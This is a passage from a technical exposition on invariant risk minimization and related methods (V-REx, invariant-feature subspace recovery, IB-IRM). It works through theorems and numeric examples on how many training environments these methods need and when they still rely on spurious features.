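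When the variances are 1, $\tilde\mu$ is the distance from the origin to the flat surface through the training means. In the example, this surface is the line through $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which passes 2.12 from the origin. Each new environment in general position adds a dimension to the surface. With $d_e + 1$ environments, the surface fills the space, so the distance is zero and no usable direction is left.

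The first non-degeneracy condition requires the means to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three means on one line. The second requires a certain ratio, calculated from the means and variances, to differ between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that randomly drawn parameters violate these conditions with probability zero, but the second condition always fails when $E$ is exactly $d_e + 1$. In that case the means satisfy only one linear relation, $\sum_e c_e \mu_e = 0$, and the ratio equals $\sum_e c_e\sigma_e^2 / \sum_e c_e$ for every environment.

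This does no harm if the variances are equal, because the rest of the proof still works, as the three-environment example illustrates. If they differ, IRM can fail with $d_e + 1$ environments. Suppose there is one spurious feature, with mean 2 and variance 1 in one environment and mean 3 and variance 2 in the other. The invariant feature is as before. The score $3.24z_c + 2z_e$ has these properties when $y = +1$:

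| Environment | Mean of score | Variance of score | Best weight on score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_e = 2,\ \sigma_e^2 = 1$ | 7.24 | 14.47 | 1 | 97.1% |
| $\mu_e = 3,\ \sigma_e^2 = 2$ | 9.24 | 18.47 | 1 | 98.4% |

A representation that outputs only this score satisfies the constraint in both environments and is much more accurate than the optimal invariant predictor, which reaches 84.1%. Such solutions exist for a range of means and variances, but adding one more environment generally removes them. IRM therefore needs $d_e + 1$ environments when the variances are equal, and may need $d_e + 2$ when they differ.

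Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the theorem in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as the environment stayed the same. With up to six training environments, IRM generally performed like ERM and failed when the correlations flipped. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. This agreement with theory depended on careful tuning, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution until the researchers found a suitable penalty weight and learning rate. In a few runs, IRM also found the invariant predictor with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that with six environments the better-scoring spurious solution is a single point, which the optimizer may miss.

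### Classifiers that use only spurious features

A classifier that relies slightly on a spurious feature might still do well in most new environments. Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues rules out the hope that IRM's constraint limits the reliance to a small amount. If $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, a classifier that uses *only* spurious features can satisfy the constraint. With balanced labels, it makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where

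$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu > \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}$$

The two sides measure how well the spurious combination and the invariant features separate the classes. (Unbalanced labels add a second, mild condition.) In the example the two sides are 2.12 and 1, and the last row of the first table gives the accuracies. IRM would not return this classifier, because adding $z_c$ lowers the risk further, but the constraint alone does not exclude it.

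How often the inequality holds depends on the geometry of the means. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated random means and found that, with unit variances, the left side is close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$. If the invariant means also come from a standard normal distribution, the right side is about $\sqrt{d_c}$. The purely spurious classifier therefore keeps its advantage until $E$ reaches roughly $d_e - d_c$, which is about 90 environments for 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions.

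### Penalizing differences in risk

Other objectives use different tests of invariance. V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes the variance of the risk across training environments:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}_e\!\left(R^e(f)\right)$$

A predictor that depends on an unstable feature should have a higher loss in some environments than in others, and the penalty discourages such differences. In the two-environment example, the penalty has no effect because the joint distribution of $z_c$, $p^\top z_e$ and the label is the same in both environments. The spurious classifier therefore has equal risks and a penalty of zero. Its average risk is also lower than that of $2z_c$, so its penalized objective is lower for every value of $\lambda$.

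Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the lower bound to V-REx for $E \le d_e$ environments. If the environments have equal variances, the direction from IRM's proof gives equal risks. If the variances differ, it doesn't, so they choose $p$ such that $p^\top\mu_e = \sigma_e\tilde\mu$. The purely spurious classifier then has an error rate of $F(-\tilde\mu)$ in every environment. With the error rate as the risk, this classifier achieves a better value of V-REx's objective than the optimal invariant predictor if $\tilde\mu$ is large enough.

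V-REx does succeed in the three-environment example if $\lambda$ is large enough to force the risks to be equal. With equal variances, the risk of a linear score depends on the environment only through the score's mean. Equal risks therefore require equal means, which again requires zero weight on both spurious features.

### Nonlinear representations

In the linear case, each environment removes one spurious combination. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that counting in this way does not work if the representation can be an arbitrary function of the input. They construct a predictor that behaves invariantly on almost all training data and like ERM elsewhere. For unit spurious variances, the construction is as follows:

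1. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around $\mu_e$ and around $-\mu_e$ for each training environment, with $\epsilon$ slightly above 1. These are the centers of the spurious features for the two classes.
2. If $z_e$ falls inside any ball, output $z_c$ and replace $z_e$ with zero.
3. If $z_e$ falls outside all the balls, output both $z_c$ and $z_e$.
4. Apply the weights that ERM would learn to the result.

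In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean. With $d_e = 1000$ that distance is about 31.6, while the radius is 38.7 for $\epsilon = 1.5$. The theorem bounds the share of training points outside the balls by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

which is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ here. No realistic training set would contain such a point.

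The constructed predictor doesn't satisfy IRM's constraint exactly, but its penalty is tiny. The penalty shrinks with the square of the probability of landing outside the balls, while the reduction in average risk from using $z_e$ there shrinks only in proportion to that probability. For any fixed penalty weight, the reduction in risk therefore exceeds the penalty once the dimension is high enough, so the predictor has a better objective value than the optimal invariant one.

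Even ordinary new environments can fall outside the balls. Suppose each coordinate of each spurious mean comes from a standard normal distribution. In 1,000 dimensions, a new mean is then typically about 45 units from every old center. The squared distance of a test point from an old center is about $1000 + 45^2 \approx 3000$, twice the limit of 1500. Nearly all the test points are therefore outside the balls, where the predictor is identical to ERM. If the new environment also reverses the correlations strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

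The predictor avoids this failure on an exact mirror image of a training environment. The spurious features there have the same two centers, $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, with the labels exchanged, so the points land inside the balls, where the predictor correctly ignores $z_e$. The failure requires means that are both reversed and far from all the training centers, so a simple flip test could miss it.

The construction extends to V-REx because only the rare points outside the balls can make the risks differ between environments. The construction proves that a bad predictor with a good objective value exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. This predictor and the invariant one almost never differ on the training data, so the architecture and the optimizer determine how a trained network behaves far from that data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM can give a nonlinear guarantee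 only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and they would expect ERM to do about as well in that case.

### The earlier upper bound

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a bound for linear regression in their original IRM paper. In their result, the input has $d$ coordinates and the representation has rank $r$, meaning that it outputs $r$ independent features. If the predictor satisfies the constraint in about

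$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments in general position, it satisfies the constraint in every allowed environment. For the dimensions of Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulation ($d = 9$ and an ideal representation of rank 3), this gives nine environments, compared with seven under Theorem 5.1. The models differ, so the comparison is only rough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues raise three objections to the bound. It grows with the number of input coordinates, which for images far exceeds the number of underlying features. IRM's objective does not control the rank that the bound assumes. The bound is also only an upper bound, so it does not show what happens with fewer environments.

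However, the dependence on rank matters. The misleading score $3.24z_c + 2z_e$ is a rank-1 representation on two inputs, for which the formula gives three environments, one more than the example had.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The gradient calculation for their three-equation example helps explain why. Suppose that $X_2$ has ten coordinates instead of one, each a different multiple of $Y$ plus unit noise. The last term of the gradient, $b_2^2$, then becomes the sum of the ten squared weights. Two environments still force this sum to zero, which removes all ten spurious features at once. These environments differ only in the noise level of $X_1$ and $Y$, while the equations for $X_2$ stay the same. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, each environment has its own arbitrary vector of spurious means.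 The number of environments a method needs therefore depends on how the environments differ as well as on the number of spurious features.

### Recovering the invariant features directly

In response to these negative results, *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduced two algorithms for the linear Gaussian model. Both find the input directions that contain no spurious features, then run ERM on those directions alone. This avoids IRM's non-convex optimization problem.

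The algorithms work on the scrambled input $x = Az_c + Bz_e$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ together form the invertible mixing matrix. ISR-Mean uses the class means:

1. In each environment, average the inputs of the positive examples. With unlimited data, the average is $\bar{x}_e = A\mu_c + B\mu_e$.
2. Subtract the overall mean of these averages. The term $A\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, so it cancels and leaves $B(\mu_e - \bar\mu)$, where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the $\mu_e$.
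3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how much the averages vary along each. The amount of variation is called an eigenvalue.
4. Keep the $d_c$ directions with the smallest eigenvalues, project all the training inputs onto them, and fit a linear classifier with ERM.

The proof is short. With at least $d_e + 1$ environments in general position, the centered averages vary in every direction that the spurious features can produce. A direction $u$ therefore has an eigenvalue of zero only if $u^\top B = 0$, and then

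$$u^\top x = u^\top A z_c + u^\top B z_e = u^\top A z_c$$

The projected input contains only invariant features. There are exactly $d_c$ independent directions of this kind, so the projection keeps all the invariant information. ERM on the projected data finds the optimal invariant predictor, because the relation between $z_c$ and the label is the same in all environments.

In the three-environment example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.09 and 1.69, and the direction with eigenvalue 0 is $z_c$. With only the first two environments, both $z_c$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction that caused IRM to fail, have eigenvalue 0. The class means do not vary along either direction, so ISR-Mean cannot tell them apart and can do no better than IRM. But ISR-Mean does solve the example with one spurious feature and unequal variances, in which IRM fails with two environments. The data contain enough information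 in that example, and IRM fails because of its constraint.

ISR-Cov uses the spread of the data within a class. For the positive examples, the covariance matrix in environment $e$ is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top$. Subtracting the matrix of one environment from that of another gives

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top$$

The invariant part cancels in this difference, so the eigenvalues are zero for the directions with $u^\top B = 0$ and nonzero for all the others. ISR-Cov keeps the $d_c$ directions whose eigenvalues are closest to zero and runs ERM on them. Two environments are enough for any number of spurious dimensions, provided that $\sigma_1^2 \ne \sigma_2^2$. No method can work with only one, because a single environment does not distinguish invariant features from spurious ones.

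If the spurious variance in the second environment of the original example were 2 instead of 1, the difference would be zero for $z_c$ and $-1$ for both spurious features, and ISR-Cov would succeed. With all variances equal to 1, the difference is zero everywhere and the algorithm learns nothing.

### What subspace recovery assumes

Both algorithms need fewer environments because they make strong assumptions about the data. They require linear mixing, because they look for fixed directions in the input. They also take the number of invariant dimensions $d_c$ as given. With unlimited data, a user could instead find $d_c$ by counting the zero eigenvalues, but with finite samples every estimated eigenvalue contains noise, so the user has to decide which ones are small enough to treat as zero.

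These algorithms differ most clearly from IRM in requiring the invariant features to have a stable distribution *within each class*. IRM needs only a stable relation from features to label. In the earlier example, where $y = +1$ has probability $1/(1+e^{-2z_c})$, one environment contained only $z_c = \pm0.5$ and another only $z_c = \pm2$. The mean of $z_c$ in the positive class is therefore 0.23 in the first and 1.93 in the second. Because this mean changes, ISR-Mean would discard $z_c$ as spurious. IRM would keep it, since the same rule is optimal in both environments.

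ISR-Cov also depends on the model's assumption that, within each environment, all the spurious features have the same variance, $\sigma_e^2$. If only the first spurious feature became noisier in the second environment, the second spurious feature would have the same variance in both environments and would look invariant, so two environments would no longer be enough.

The Gaussian model also makes the problem harder than necessary by assuming that the two classes have opposite means, so the negative examples only repeat the information in the positive ones. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, the longer 2023 version of this work, drops this assumption and considers $k$ classes with separate means. It proves that $\lceil d_e/k \rceil + 1$ environments are enough (the brackets mean rounding up), because each class supplies $E - 1$ differences between environments and the algorithm needs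 $k(E-1) \ge d_e$. With 100 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, the requirement falls from 101 environments to 11.

Matching whole feature distributions across environments is another way to reduce the number of environments needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant of the Gaussian model in which ERM and IRM both fail unless the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of spurious dimensions, $d_e$. The paper's matching algorithm succeeds with high probability when the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$.

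### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that the linear count depends on the model and method. Zhou and colleagues study a regression model in which the spurious features are multiples of the target. They prove that the invariant directions are identifiable, apart from exceptional cases, if the differences between the environments' multipliers span all the spurious dimensions, which again requires $d_e + 1$ environments. They present this condition only as sufficient, because fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler, structured way.

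Fewer environments may also be enough when the inputs are meaningful variables and the task is to choose among them. In the first two-environment example, a search over subsets of the unscrambled features would reject every subset containing a spurious feature, because the best weights for that subset change between environments. The misleading direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ is a fixed combination of two features, so no subset isolates it. Rotating the inputs would remove this advantage.

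Even for variable selection, two environments can fail to determine which features are invariant. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives three examples with two input features. In each, two different sets of features are invariant across the first two environments, but only one remains invariant when a third is added. That set is sometimes the larger one, so a rule that always prefers fewer features would sometimes choose the wrong set. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) added environments one at a time, up to five, in a toy regression. Its method recovered the exact invariant set more often once the third environment was included, while a baseline that pooled the data improved little.

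*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) treats identifiability and computation as separate issues. With unlimited data, a finite number of environments can identify the invariant variables under a minimal condition, but this does not guarantee that a fast algorithm exists for finding them.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with only two environments. One input is a spurious multiple of the target, and the others contain a single predictive combination of a few variables. An exhaustive search finds this combination from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. If a related search problem is hard, as they assume, no algorithm can find the combination efficiently. Finding it would be just as hard without the spurious input, so the example shows that the problem may remain hard with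 two environments, but not that spurious features make it hard.

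## Theory: labels fixed by the invariant features, and shifts in those features

In the Gaussian model, the spurious features contain information about the label that the invariant features lack, and enough training environments reveal which features are unstable. Ahuja and colleagues studied classification tasks in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label. In these tasks, adding environments may not help IRM.

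### Fully and partially informative features

Invariant features $Z_{\text{inv}}$ are fully informative if, given their values, the label $Y$ is independent of the rest of the input $X$ in every environment:

$$Y \perp X \mid Z_{\text{inv}}$$

If this condition does not hold in at least one environment, the invariant features are partially informative. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) still uses this distinction to discuss when IRM fails.

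The two cases have different causal graphs. In the fully informative case, arrows run from the invariant features to both the label and the spurious features, with no arrow between the label and the spurious features. For example, if the label depends only on an animal's shape, the grass adds no information about the label once we know the shape. In the partially informative case, an arrow runs from the label to the spurious features. The invariant features may cause the label, as in the three-equation example of Arjovsky and colleagues, or the label may cause both groups of features, as in the Gaussian model. Either way, the spurious features reflect random variation in the label that the invariant features cannot predict.

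For the fully informative case, Ahuja and colleagues use this model:

$$Y \leftarrow \mathbf{1}[w^* \cdot Z_{\text{inv}} \ge 0] \oplus N, \qquad X \leftarrow S(Z_{\text{inv}}, Z_{\text{spu}})$$

The first term is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. The noise $N$ is 1 with probability $q < 1/2$, in which case $\oplus$ (exclusive or) flips the label. $N$ is independent of both groups of features, and $S$ is an invertible mixing matrix. The boundary and the noise rate are the same in every environment, but the distributions of $Z_{\text{inv}}$ and $Z_{\text{spu}}$ may differ between environments. The lowest possible error is $q$ in every environment.

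This model removes the signal that IRM relies on, because the best prediction from all the inputs is the same in every environment. A representation that discards nothing therefore satisfies IRM's constraint. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that ERM and IRM reach the same solution with unlimited data when the distribution of the label given the whole input does not change across environments.

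Ahuja and colleagues argue in the same paper that many human-labelled datasets are of this kind, because a person labelling a cow looks at the animal and ignores the background. They allow for an exception when the object is blurred and the labeller has to guess from the scene. The argument also requires that labelling mistakes be unrelated to the background. If annotators mislabel cows more often on beaches than in pastures, the background helps to predict the recorded label, and the animal's shape is only partially informative. The argument does not apply to labels that record a later event, such as whether a patient fell ill, because they do not come from a person looking at the input.

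In the original version of the colored digits, the color follows the noisy label. In a variant, the color depends on the digit itself, so the shape is fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues wanted to explain why IRM beat ERM by about 50 percentage points on the original but had no advantage on the variant.

### The two-bit example

Their simplest example has one invariant and one spurious feature, each with two possible values. Here the values are −1 and +1 instead of the original 0 and 1, which simplifies the algebra. The invariant feature $z_{\text{inv}}$ is a fair coin flip and the label is equal to it. In environment $e$, the spurious feature $z_{\text{spu}}$ agrees with $z_{\text{inv}}$ with probability $p^e > 1/2$. A linear classifier predicts the sign of

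$$w_{\text{inv}}\, z_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\, z_{\text{spu}}$$

If $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$, the first term always outweighs the second, so the prediction is correct for all four combinations of values. For example, the weights 1 and 0.9 give these scores:

| $z_{\text{inv}}$ (also the label) | $z_{\text{spu}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
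| −1 | −1 | −1.9 |

Every such classifier has zero error in every training environment. No classifier can do better, so all of them satisfy IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate. A new environment changes only how often the four rows occur, so even infinitely many environments would not rule out any of these classifiers.

The classifier in the table would still give the correct labels if the correlation between the spurious feature and the label were completely reversed. It fails only when the spurious feature takes a new value. At $z_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $z_{\text{spu}} = -2$, the score is $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, which gives the wrong label. Only a classifier with $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$ is correct for all values of $z_{\text{spu}}$.

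Maximizing the margin also finds the safe classifier in this example. The boundary farthest from the training points depends on $z_{\text{inv}}$ alone, and gradient descent slowly approaches it. Ahuja and colleagues warn that this result is specific to the example, and that a maximum-margin classifier may still use spurious features when the labels are noisy and the inputs are scrambled.

### When the invariant features move

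Theorem 2 of Ahuja and colleagues shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the minimum error $q$ in every environment if the distribution of the invariant features can shift arbitrarily. The theorem assumes that these features are bounded in the training environments and that the true boundary separates them with a gap on both sides.

Two training points are enough to show why. Let the invariant features be $(1, 0.5)$ for positive examples and $(-1, -0.5)$ for negative ones, and consider two possible labelling directions $w^*$:

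| Point | Score for $w^* = (1, 0)$ | Score for $w^* = (1, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.5)$ | 1 | 1.25 |
| $(-1, -0.5)$ | −1 | −1.25 |
| $(0.2, -1)$ | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Both directions give the training points the same labels, but they give the third point, $(0.2, -1)$, different labels. An algorithm receives the same data under either rule, so it returns the same classifier, and that classifier's prediction at the third point is wrong under one of the two rules. Under that rule, the error in a test environment that contains only this point is $1-q$ instead of $q$.

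The general proof tilts the boundary slightly. Let $w^*$ have length 1, let $c$ be the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary, and let $M$ be an upper bound on the length of the training points. Adding a vector $\gamma$ to $w^*$ changes the score of a training point by at most $\lVert\gamma\rVert M$. If $\lVert\gamma\rVert \le c/(2M)$, no score changes by more than $c/2$. Every score is at least $c$ in absolute value, so every point keeps its label. Infinitely many labelling rules therefore fit the training data, and an algorithm's answer can be correct for only one of them.

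A learner given only the invariant features would face the same ambiguity, because the argument does not involve spurious features. The theorem is therefore about extrapolation in general, and better methods for removing spurious features cannot resolve the ambiguity.

The argument needs both conditions on the training data. If the training points filled a small disc around the origin, with no gap, any two classifiers with different directions would label some points in the disc differently, so unlimited data would identify the boundary. If the points had a gap but extended without limit along the boundary, as with $z_1 = \pm1$ and every value of $z_2$, any tilted boundary would mislabel some distant point. The proof also needs at least two invariant dimensions, because the model's boundary passes through the origin and, with only one feature, the boundary can only be the origin itself. If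 the cutoff were unknown, one feature would be enough to create the same ambiguity.

Bounded features are a realistic assumption for images because pixel values have a fixed range. A gap between classes is plausible for cows and camels, but less so for categories that merge gradually, such as mild and severe disease. Normally distributed features have neither property, but a finite sample of them can appear to have both when the class means are far from the boundary.

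The assumption about test data is much less realistic, because it allows an environment that consists entirely of the worst possible point. Suppose that the true direction is $(1, 0)$, the learner chose $(1, 0.5)$, and the test points lie evenly in all directions around the origin. The two boundaries are 26.6 degrees apart, so they disagree on only 14.8% of the points. The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not predict a high error in typical new environments. (The earlier example with a weakened invariant feature is a different case, because the boundary there stayed correct.)

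### Why linear regression can extrapolate

A numerical target gives the value of $w^* \cdot z$, but a class label gives only its sign. Suppose the training data also include the points $(1, -0.5)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$. In regression, the average target is $w_1 + 0.5w_2$ at $(1, 0.5)$ and $w_1 - 0.5w_2$ at $(1, -0.5)$. These two equations determine both weights, and so the prediction at $(0.2, -1)$ or any other point. In classification, every direction $(1, t)$ with $t$ between −2 and 2 still fits all four labels.

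This is why the guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues for linear regression holds even when test features fall outside the training range. Ahuja and colleagues show that the training data can even come from a bounded region.

Regression loses this advantage if the function need not be linear. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ agree for all $x \le 1$ but differ at $x = 2$. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, distinguish interventions that keep the inputs within the training range from those that extend it. When interventions extend the range, their guarantee also requires that any two candidate functions that agree on the training range agree everywhere. They show that this condition is necessary when the class of candidate functions is flexible enough. Linear functions satisfy it if the training inputs vary in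 every direction.

Classification can also avoid the impossibility result of Theorem 2 if the labels are noisier near the boundary, because the theorem assumes that label noise does not depend on the distance to the boundary. Suppose that the probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-w^* \cdot z})$ instead of $1-q$ on one side and $q$ on the other. Under $w^* = (1, 0)$, the share of positive labels is 73.1% at both $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. Under $w^* = (1, 0.5)$, the shares are 77.7% and 67.9%. Unlimited data would therefore distinguish the two directions, even though their most likely labels are the same.

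### Support overlap

The support of a feature is the set of values it can take. Support overlap means that test values lie in the region covered by the training data, although their frequencies may change. Theorem 3 of Ahuja and colleagues assumes support overlap for the invariant features and addresses what happens to the spurious ones. It again assumes that the features are bounded in training and that the invariant ones are strictly separable.

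- If every *combination* of invariant and spurious values at test time lies in the region covered by training, both ERM and IRM succeed. Some of their solutions still use spurious features, but this does no harm.
- If the spurious features may take values outside their training range, ERM and IRM both fail. Their solutions include classifiers with nonzero spurious weights, and each such classifier is wrong for some value of the spurious features.

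The two-bit example illustrates both parts. The weights 1 and 0.9 always give the correct label when $z_{\text{spu}}$ is $\pm1$, but can give the wrong one when it is −2. "Fail" here means that the objective does not exclude a bad classifier, though a particular training run may still find a good one.

The first part's reference to combinations matters because a classifier can fail on new pairs of familiar feature values. If $z_{\text{spu}}$ equals $z_{\text{inv}}$ in every training example, the classifier with score $z_{\text{inv}} + 2z_{\text{spu}}$ also has zero training error. A correlation flip then introduces no new value of either feature, but it creates the unseen pairs $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and this classifier gets both wrong.

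Support overlap protects ERM only when the invariant features are fully informative. In the Gaussian model, the supports always overlap because every value has positive density in every environment. ERM still failed after the flip in the worked example, because the spurious feature improved training accuracy and therefore received a large weight. In the two-bit example, a nonzero spurious weight has no benefit, but it need not raise the error rate.

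Deng and Jia (2022) showed in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that overlap of the invariant features can be replaced by a weaker condition, that every linear classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution of these features also has the fewest errors at test time. After training on $\pm(1, 0.5)$, the test points $\pm(3, 1.5)$ satisfy this condition because every direction that separates the training points also separates them, but the point $(0.2, -1)$ does not satisfy it. The condition describes more accurately than overlap which shifts are harmless, but a user cannot check it without knowing something about the test data.

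### Adding an information bottleneck

Theorem 3 leaves open how to exclude spurious features that may leave their training range. Ahuja and colleagues use the information bottleneck principle, which favors representations that keep as little information about the input as the task allows. They measure information by entropy, which for a variable with discrete values is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. Their method, IB-IRM, solves

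$$\min_{w,\,\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} h^e(w \cdot \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \le r^{\text{th}} \;\text{ and IRM's constraint}$$

Here $h^e$ is the entropy of the classifier's score in environment $e$, and $r^{\text{th}}$ is the highest average risk the user accepts. The method returns the lowest-entropy predictor among the invariant ones whose average risk is at most $r^{\text{th}}$. IB-ERM solves the same problem without IRM's invariance constraint.

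In the two-bit example with $p^e = 0.9$, the score $z_{\text{inv}}$ has two equally likely values and an entropy of 1 bit. The score $z_{\text{inv}} + 0.9z_{\text{spu}}$ has four possible values and an entropy of 1.47 bits. The score $z_{\text{spu}}$ also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it makes errors 10% of the time, so an error threshold of zero excludes it. The bottleneck therefore selects $z_{\text{inv}}$.

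The first part of Theorem 4 generalizes this to many features. It assumes that the spurious features in training are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise with mean zero, $Z_{\text{spu}} = AZ_{\text{inv}} + W$. A score with weights $a$ and $b$ on the two groups is then

$$a \cdot Z_{\text{inv}} + b \cdot Z_{\text{spu}} = (a + bA) \cdot Z_{\text{inv}} + b \cdot W$$

If this score has the minimum error $q$, it must be on the correct side of zero for every value of $W$. Because $W$ has mean zero, some of its values move the score toward the boundary or leave it unchanged, so the first term alone must also be on the correct side. Dropping $b \cdot W$ therefore keeps all the predictions the same. It also lowers the entropy, because adding independent noise to a bounded variable always increases entropy, so the lowest-entropy solution has $b = 0$. If the invariant features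 satisfy support overlap, this solution has error $q$ in every environment.

The second part of the theorem covers linear regression with partially informative features. With $d$ input coordinates and more than $2d$ environments in general position, IRM's constraint identifies the invariant predictor, and the bottleneck does not interfere if the risk threshold is suitable. The guarantees are as follows:

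| Setting | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, fully informative; invariant features may leave training range | No | No | No | No |
| Classification, fully informative; only spurious features may leave it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification, fully informative; all combinations covered in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression, partially informative; either group may leave it | No | Yes | No | Yes |

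Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when a user does not know which kind of features a task has. But the guarantee for classification assumes that the threshold $r^{\text{th}}$ is set to the noise rate $q$, which is usually also unknown.

### The practical objective

Entropy is hard to optimize directly, so Ahuja and colleagues replace it with the variance of the predictions over the pooled training data. Among continuous distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a low variance limits the entropy. Adding this term to IRMv1 gives

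$$\min_\Phi \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 + \gamma \operatorname{Var}(\Phi) \right]$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the practical version of IB-ERM, and setting $\gamma = 0$ gives IRMv1.

The two-bit example shows exactly what the variance term does. Let $x = w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ and $y = w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{spu}}$. These are the score multiplied by the label when the two features agree and when they disagree. With $p$ as the average probability of agreement and $\ell$ as the loss, the IB-ERM objective is proportional to

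$$p\left[\ell(x) + \gamma x^2\right] + (1-p)\left[\ell(y) + \gamma y^2\right]$$

Both brackets contain the same function, so the same value minimizes both. Therefore $x = y$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$ for any $p$ below 1 and any positive $\gamma$. Ahuja and colleagues derive this for the exponential loss, and the same algebra works for the logistic loss. They also show that the penalty speeds up training.

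Variance is only a substitute for entropy. It depends on the scale of the predictions, and a low-variance score can still take many values. Deng and Jia attribute some of the uneven results of their bottleneck method to this substitution.

### When the bottleneck selects the wrong feature

A low-entropy feature is not necessarily an invariant one. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two invariant bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, both fair coin flips:

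$$Y \leftarrow X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus N, \qquad X_{\text{spu}} \leftarrow Y \oplus V$$

Let the noise $N$ flip the label 25% of the time, and let $V$ flip the spurious bit 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Exclusive or is not linear, so the classifier may be any function of the selected features. The invariant bits have a combined entropy of 2 bits, and the best classifier that uses them has an error of 25%. IB-ERM selects the spurious bit because it has an entropy of 1 bit and an error of 10% or 20%. If the spurious bit's flip rate rises to 90% at test time, the error also rises to 90%.

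IRM's constraint excludes the spurious bit because the probability of the label given $X_{\text{spu}}$ differs between the environments. This works only with a loss that evaluates probabilities, such as the logistic loss. If the loss were the error rate, the best rule in both environments would be to copy $X_{\text{spu}}$, so the constraint would not exclude it.

Here the invariant bits are only partially informative, but Deng and Jia found that both parts of IB-IRM can fail together even with fully informative features. In one of their examples, the invariant feature is uniform on $\{-4, -3, -2, 2, 3, 4\}$ and its sign determines the label without noise. The spurious feature is $\pm1$ in one training environment and $\pm0.5$ in the other, and its sign always matches the label's. Both features allow zero training error, but the spurious one has lower entropy (1 bit versus 2.58), so IB-IRM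 selects it and misclassifies every example when its sign flips.

This does not contradict Theorem 4, because here the label produces the spurious feature, which is not a linear function of the invariant feature plus independent noise. A nonlinear representation that output only the sign of the invariant feature would also have an entropy of 1 bit, so it would only tie.

The other counterexample reverses the direction, generating the invariant feature from the spurious one plus noise. The spurious feature is constant within each training environment, so its entropy there is zero. This example is less natural because each environment contains only one class, apart from label noise.

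Deng and Jia proved more generally that ERM, IRM and both bottleneck methods fail when a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the classes across all training environments and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones. They argue that such separation is likely when there are many spurious dimensions and few environments. Their alternative is to construct altered inputs and have a person label them. This can work with a single environment, but it uses information from the added labels that the other methods don't have.

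The bottleneck can also discard invariant features that matter outside the training range. Suppose the true direction is $(1, 0.5)$ and the four training points $(\pm1, \pm0.5)$ are equally common. The true score takes four values and has an entropy of 2 bits, while the first feature alone gives the same labels and has an entropy of 1 bit. The bottleneck therefore drops the second feature. Dropping it is harmless under support overlap but gives the wrong label at $(0.2, -1)$.

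Objectives without a bottleneck can neglect invariant features too. In a toy experiment with eight invariant and eight spurious dimensions, *DivIL* (2025) found that IRMv1 and V-REx learned some invariant features much more weakly than others, a problem the paper calls "over-invariance".

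## Exact calculations with two binary features

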